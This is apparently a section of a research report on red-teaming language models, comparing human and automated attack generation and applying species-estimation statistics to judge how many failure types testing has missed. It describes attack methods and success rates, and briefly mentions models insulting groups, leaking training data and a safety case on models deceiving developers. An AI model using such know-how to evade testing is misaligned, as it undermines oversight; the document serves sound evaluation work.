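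Success also depends on who devised the methods. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) combines attack methods from a library, some from human researchers and some proposed by a language model. Against one open model, it succeeded 75% of the time with only the human methods, 78% with only the language model's and 82% with both (the text of the paper gives 86% for the combination). The gain from combining them suggests that the two sets overlap only partly. A program carried out all the attacks, so these results compare the methods, not how well people and programs carry them out.

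### Who covers more

There is less evidence on breadth. Wei and colleagues report that their automated system covered more categories of harm and found more novel attacks than a manual baseline on the model GPT-OSS-20B. But they count only successful attacks towards coverage, which favours whichever side succeeds more often, even if the human testers tried just as many categories.

Comparing new automated attacks with fixed datasets gives even weaker evidence, because the people who wrote the datasets couldn't react to the model under test, while an automated system usually can. *AutoRed* (2025) has a model write requests in roles such as engineer or pharmacist, and compares the results with existing datasets.

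The automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study covered encodings, languages, formats and disguises. The researchers noticed no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet, though they describe this as a quick impression. A model that learned from published attacks may recombine them well but produce few new kinds of attack. The researchers didn't report the same check for the human entries, so this doesn't show that people were more inventive.

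People may vary more than language models in how they write. Su and colleagues compared human-written essays with essays by language models on the same topics. The models' essays were only slightly less diverse in meaning (Vendi score 83.8 against 89.0) but about half as diverse in style (1.6 against 3.3). If attacks follow the same pattern, which nobody has yet shown, an automated corpus could cover the right subjects but far fewer of the writing styles of the people who will use the system.

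Of the 15 red-teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Both the tools and the models behind them have improved since then.

### People set the targets, machines fill the grid

In the simplest hybrid schemes, people draw up a grid of harm types and tactics, and a program searches for an attack to fill each cell. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* keeps only the most harmful result in each cell, so another variation on a hate-speech request is discarded unless it is more harmful than the one already there. This removes the incentive that led people to fill the 2022 corpus with template attacks.

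Automated attackers can quickly cover many combinations of risk category and attack strategy. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents, uses 9 risk categories and 12 strategies, which make 108 combinations. Its first 500 successful attacks included every category and every strategy. They covered more than 95 combinations in one of the two kinds of attack it tests and more than 65 in the other, which left up to about 40 combinations without a successful attack. A person would need many hours to cover the same combinations.

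When a program writes its attacks to fit a grid, they may be similar even if they fill every cell. *AutoPI* checked for this by replacing each attack's goal, and any names or addresses, with placeholders, then comparing embeddings of the remaining text, which is mostly the tactic. With one embedding model, the rival system PIMiner had a Vendi diversity score of 13.9, ahead of *AutoPI*'s versions, which scored no higher than 11.8.

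People can also supply points of view by writing personas. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a model rewrites prompts to suit these personas. Expert personas raised the success rate but concentrated the attacks on fewer strategies, making them slightly less diverse. Hiring experts with similar training raises a similar concern.

Perez and colleagues found that one sentence, refined over a few minutes, was usually enough to steer the attack-writing model towards a new subject. They also used the model to look for groups the chatbot insulted. They started with 31 protected groups and had the model generate 10,000 more. The chatbot was ruder about white men than about Jains, which a list of commonly targeted groups might not have revealed. The model's list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so the researchers recommend that people review the results.

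Humans may contribute most to red teaming by defining what counts as harm. To train an attacker that would make a model state falsehoods, Casper and colleagues first had people label 20,000 of the model's statements as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither. The attacker trained with those labels got the model to make claims about topics that misinformation often targets. Another attacker, trained with an existing dataset of true and false claims, produced toxic nonsense that the classifier based on that dataset reliably misclassified as false.

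*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes dividing the work by activity, with some steps automated, others done by people with AI assistance, and others done by people alone. This fits the evidence better than assigning the whole exercise to either people or automation.

### The gaps each side leaves

Automated attacks have a clear advantage when a program can check for the failure. Perez and colleagues searched half a million replies for passages of 13 or more consecutive words copied from the training data and found 1,709. A crowdworker would have had little chance of recognising most of these copies. Among 100,000 replies to questions about phone numbers, 3,206 contained a phone number, and some of these numbers belonged to real helplines but were given out in the wrong context.

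People's advantage is harder to demonstrate. Earlier sections described attacks that drew on a tutor's experience of university prejudice or a Nigerian student's associations with cats, but no comparison in this section tested whether a model given the same subject would have come up with them. The simulations by Feffer and colleagues don't show this either, because every attacker was a model.

Automated attacks can also inherit gaps from human-written ones. In the 2022 comparison, the classifier that judged the chatbot's replies had learned what counts as offensive from the Facebook dialogues, whose instructions named no category for dangerous advice. A developer who trains an attacker against such a classifier will get many more attacks on the harms that people had already labelled, and may not notice that other harms are missing.

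## Whether human red-teaming can support a claim of full coverage

Developers cite red-teaming when they release models, and governments have written it into policy. *CART* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming system, notes that red-teaming now counts towards product assurance in system cards (developers' descriptions of a model's tests and limits) and in NIST's guidance on generative AI. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition does not specify how much of a system a team has to test or what a developer may conclude when the team finds nothing.

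A developer might make any of four claims on the strength of red-teaming. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These failures exist | One failure that other people can reproduce | How common it is, and what else can fail |
| The team tested a listed area evenly | Counts for every entry on a published list | Everything outside the list |
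| Few types of failure remain unseen | Independent attacks sorted into types, with counts of the rare types | Types that these red-teamers would never find |
| The system is safe | Several kinds of evidence besides red-teaming | How much each kind of evidence should count |

### Failures that exist

A single reproducible failure shows that a model can fail in that way, even if it came from a narrow set of attacks, but unsuccessful attacks can't show that the model is unable to fail that way. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore treats results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

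Even this weakest claim is useful. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied in 2024, including those on GPT-4 and Bing Chat, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests turning successful attacks into test cases that the developer can rerun and including the records in the product's safety argument.

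### Even testing of a listed area

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI tests, is a good model of a coverage claim with stated limits, although its attacks come from existing research instead of a red team. It lists 17 single-turn tactics in eight categories. The benchmark covers at least one tactic in every category but, according to its documentation, not all 17. Readers can work out from this that it may include as few as 8 (47%).

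The argument for claiming coverage is that a developer can plan and pay for the testing and let others check it. *STAR* adds that directing red-teamers to chosen risks costs nothing extra. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), though critical of red-teaming, supports part of this argument. It found that red-teaming works better when the organisers define flaws clearly enough for everyone to agree when someone has found one. A leaked credit card number meets that condition, but unfairness meets it only if people first agree on what fairness means.

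Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that red-teaming tends to concentrate on risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. If a list of risks is drawn up in that way, attacks spread evenly over it can still miss the dangerous advice and long conversations described earlier.

A developer can also attach a failure rate to each entry on the list. If n independent attacks on an entry all fail, the true success rate of such attacks is, with 95% confidence, below

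1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If all 95 attacks on one entry in the list fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate for that entry is about 3.1%. If the list has 30 entries and the developer wants to be 95% confident about all of them at once, the limit for each rises to about 6.5%, because there are more chances for an entry to pass by luck.

Few red-team attacks are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research arm of the security company APIsec, points out that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person and no shared history. By that count, 20 people who each spend a day on one entry without success have produced 20 trials. This puts a 95% upper confidence limit of about 14% on the chance that a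 day's work succeeds, not on the success rate of a single message.

### Estimating types that nobody has seen

Ecologists who sample the animals in a forest have a similar problem. They find the common species but miss many rare ones, and they want to know how many they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which a program tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and what the software does with it, such as the path it takes through the code, corresponds to the species. In red-teaming, a successful attack would be the animal and the type of failure would be the species.

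The estimates use the number of attacks, n, the number of types seen exactly once, f₁, and the number seen exactly twice, f₂. The Good-Turing estimator, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the unseen mass, the probability that the next attack belongs to a type not yet observed:

unseen mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) compares estimating what a sample has missed to drawing coloured balls from an urn and asking how likely the next ball is to have a new colour. If many colours have turned up only once, there are probably more to come, but a new colour is unlikely if every colour has turned up dozens of times.

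A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the number of missing types:

missing types ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

If no type has turned up exactly twice, f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ 2 replaces it.

Suppose a developer has 500 successful attacks of 80 types. Red-teamers found 40 of the types once, 10 twice and the other 30 more often. The unseen mass, the share of further successes that should be of a new type, is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. The number of missing types is at least 40² ÷ (2 × 10), or 80, as many as the team has found.

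The developer could truthfully report that 92% of further successful attacks would be of known types, or that the team has found at most half of all types. Both figures are correct because the missing types are individually rare. If 80 missing types share 8% of the probability, each has about a 0.1% chance of turning up in the next success. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao's formula to music, likewise explains that the formula gives a minimum count of missing species, so the coverage calculated from it is a maximum.

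Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) also gives a formula for what further testing would find. With f₀ as the estimated number of missing types and m as the number of further successes,

new types ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ ÷ (n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

In this example, another 500 successes should reveal about 31 new types and reduce the unseen mass to about 4.8%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 2,100 further successes, or about 65,000 attempts at the 3.2% success rate of the 2026 prompt-injection contest.

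### How precise the estimate is

Even under ideal conditions, 500 successes are a small sample. Lee and Böhme report that the average error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most 2 ÷ (n + 1), which is no more than 0.4 percentage points for n = 500. But the estimate from a single sample can be much further off.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimator to study rare facts, quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of types. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than

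1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ n)

With 500 successes and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is about 23 percentage points, so the unseen mass could be between 0 and 31%. The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible mix. A standard large-sample approximation gives a range of about 5% to 11%. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points, the developer would need more than 10,000 successes.

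### Copying and shared habits

All these calculations assume that each attack is an independent draw from the same source. But red-teamers copy and adapt attacks, which can change the estimates without anyone learning more about the model.

Adding 500 variations on a common template to the invented corpus doubles n and cuts the estimated unseen mass from 8% to 4%. Copies of rare attacks distort the estimated number of missing types even more. If red-teamers find 20 of the 40 attacks that appear only once on a shared board and copy each one once, f₁ falls to 20, f₂ rises to 30, and the estimated minimum number of missing types falls from 80 to 7.

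A bonus for new types would push the estimates the other way, because red-teamers would avoid repeating known attacks and more types would appear only once. A developer therefore can't assume that the estimates err on the safe side.

Attack types that nobody in the pool would try don't affect the estimate. The 2022 Anthropic crowdworkers submitted no role-play attacks, so role-play could not add to the number of types seen once. The 8% in the example is the chance that the next successful attack by the same people, under the same instructions and against the same model, is of a new type, but a developer usually wants to know about the next failure among users.

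Kaur shows that a test that finds no failures places no limit on the failure rate in real use without some further assumption connecting the test prompts to real use, because a harm might be very rare among the prompts and very common in use. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Since the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

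### What counts as a type

The estimates for the same 500 attacks depend heavily on how reviewers divide failures into types. If they split each of the ten twice-seen types in the example into two types seen once each, f₁ becomes 60 and f₂ becomes 0. The unseen mass rises to 12%, and the minimum number of missing types rises from 80 to 1,770. If they instead merge 30 of the once-seen types into common ones, the unseen mass is 2% and the minimum is 5.

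There may be no single correct way to divide attacks into types. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* describes its own attack categories as "design choices, not natural kinds". It counted 2,521 distinct groups of attacks in the research literature, but its classification has only 507 entries. A very coarse list can hide gaps in coverage. If reviewers sort 1,000 attacks with 20 broad tags and use each tag several times, the estimated unseen mass is zero because no type appears exactly once, regardless of what the red-teamers missed.

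Judges introduce another error, because failures that they overlook are never counted. Böhme makes a similar point about software testing, where a guarantee covers only the vulnerabilities that the analysis can recognise. Labelling can also hide novelty. The labelling program used in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* probably missed a larger share of new or little-known attacks than of established ones, and the researchers warn that this could make a field appear to be running out of new ideas.

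Many attacks also belong to several types at once, and attempts in the 2026 contest combined four tactics on average. *STADS* includes a version of the model for inputs that belong to several species, which can handle these attacks if reviewers label every tactic. Assigning each attack to its dominant tactic, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* does, simplifies the counts but discards the combinations.

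### Changing models and rare, grave harms

Developers often train a model on the failures that red-teamers find, which changes the model being sampled. For software whose state changes between tests, Böhme suggests restoring the same state before each test. The equivalent in red-teaming is to test one fixed version of the model and start every attack in a new conversation. The estimate would apply only to that version, and the developer would need new attacks to make the same claim about the next one.

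Unseen mass also measures the probability of undiscovered failures, not their severity. Suppose a grave failure would account for one in every 100,000 successful attacks. An unseen mass of 1% leaves room for 1,000 different failures that rare, though it would look reassuring in a report.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes multiplying the probability of each poorly covered situation by a weight for its consequences. This would help with harms that the developer has listed but barely tested, but not with harms nobody has thought of, because nobody can assign them a weight.

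### Whether anyone has tried this on red-team data

No published study appears to have applied Good-Turing or Chao's formula to a corpus of human red-team attacks. The closest studies use other kinds of data or address other questions.

Pal and colleagues estimated how much of a system's use falls into situations with too few examples. In a set of 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis, about 95% of the probability lay in groups with fewer than five examples. They present the method as a form of Good-Turing estimation but calculated their published figures from the observed shares, so situations absent from the data have a probability of zero.

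*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illicit tasks, plots the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of strategies. This curve shows how quickly attackers achieve a set goal, but not how many types of failure remain to be found. The running total of successes in the 2026 contest has the same limitation.

The 2026 contest had five families of near-identical attacks, four of which came from one participant each and the fifth from nine people. If each participant counts as one draw, f₁ is 4 and f₂ is 0, and Chao's formula gives a rough estimate of at least six more families that further participants might have found. Five families are far too few for a reliable estimate, but counting by person prevents one participant's copies from inflating the numbers.

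The estimators might work for real red-teaming, even though people adapt their attacks to earlier results. Böhme tested them on AFL, a fuzzer that also uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of running time, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But AFL runs far more tests than any group of people could, and the software determines which path an input takes, so assigning an input to a species requires no human judgment.

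Forecasts from small human-written corpora may need more caution. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) proposes a correction that moves the forecast of new types towards half the maximum when the sample is fragile. For 500 further attacks, which could add at most 500 new types, a very fragile sample would give a forecast close to 250, compared with 31 from the standard formula. Such a forecast mainly means that the sample is too weak to predict anything.

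Researchers could test the estimators on existing corpora. They would divide the red-teamers at random into two groups, sort all the successful attacks into types without knowing who wrote them, and use the first group's attacks to predict how many new types the second group would add. Dividing by person matters because having one person's attacks in both groups would make the predictions look more accurate than they are. If the predictions held for several corpora and several ways of defining types, a developer could begin to use the estimators, but only for people recruited and instructed in the same way.

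### Red-teaming as proof of safety

Claims of safety are also hard to support because detecting rare failures takes very large samples. Kaur calculates how many independent attempts are needed before a model with a given failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A 1% rate requires 299 attempts, a 0.1% rate about 3,000, and a 0.001% rate about 300,000. Kaur uses these figures partly to defend testing, since a clean result is strong evidence against common failures. Zero failures in 520 prompts, for example, is stronger evidence against a 1% failure rate than a single failure would be for it.

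Skilled red-teamers can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed set of prompts, but only if the developer knows how often they succeed. Suppose a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These figures follow from illustrative rates given by Kaur, who recommends measuring a team against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, though few developers publish such a measurement.

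Developers sometimes cite effort rather than coverage. The subtitle of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on a safeguard, refers to thousands of hours of red-teaming. The researchers estimated the hours from the periods when participants were active, calibrated the result against a survey, and acknowledge that participants may have overstated their time. Hours measure how hard people tried to reach a particular goal, but not how many different things they tried.

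Not all developers claim that much. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative evaluation. Still, in a survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence agreed at least somewhat that outside red teams should test powerful models before deployment.

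The best-known criticism comes from the same 2024 paper, which argues that offering red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. Part of the evidence is that none of the six exercises led the developer to withhold the model, and the public often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the team found. Red-teamers short of time also returned to risks where harmful output was easy to produce, so they may have left harder ones untested. The paper still recommends red-teaming, alongside other evaluations and with better documentation.

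Friedler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from observing DEF CON in 2023. They argue that red-teaming fails when organisers intend it as "a seal of approval", because it can assess a system only on the tests people ran. They recommend combining it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, and setting aside resources before the exercise starts to fix the problems it finds.

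Official assessments have since adopted much of this caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

Safety engineers usually support a claim that a dangerous failure is absent with several kinds of evidence, including formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for departing from this practice in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The company argued that its models lacked the abilities needed to deceive their developers, but the reviewers found that it relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and did not explain why such tests were enough. A safety claim based on human red-teaming alone would be open to the same objection.

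### What a developer has to disclose

Most published results don't contain enough detail for outsiders to check even a bounded claim. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures showed how much the trials depended on one another.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply worse than a fixed refusal. The researchers sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of bad replies. So readers can estimate how many prompts are dangerous, but not how often a user would receive a harmful reply.

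A reader who wants to check a claim about coverage needs to know:

- the full list of harm types, tactics and uses, who wrote it, and the number of attacks on every entry, including the zeros
- the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and any changes during the exercise
- the instructions, examples and earlier attacks that people saw, which Feffer and colleagues treat as part of the method in their 2026 study
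- how many people took part, how the developer recruited and paid them, and how many attacks each one wrote
- the attempts and successes for each entry, what counted as one trial, and who judged the results
- how the developer identified and counted near-copies
- the areas that the team knowingly left untested, which Feffer and colleagues asked developers to report in 2024

A developer who claims that few types remain unseen should also publish f₁ and f₂, counted both by attack and by person, and repeat the estimate with at least one other reasonable way of dividing attacks into types. If the estimated minimum number of missing types changes from 80 to 1,770, readers will know not to rely on either figure.

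A developer could make a modest claim that others can test. For example, it might report that 100 people each made one attempt, in English, on each of 30 listed combinations of harm type and tactic, against one fixed version of the model. If nobody succeeded on a combination, the success rate for similar people making a single attempt is probably below about 3%. The developer would also state that nobody tested other languages, uploaded files or conversations lasting more than a day.

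Publishing the attacks could help malicious users and let developers train their models to pass the test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its attacks private for both reasons. Publishing counts, instructions and lists of attack types is much less risky. An independent organisation could hold the full corpus, rerun a sample of the attacks and check the labels, so that the public wouldn't have to rely on the developer's sorting.
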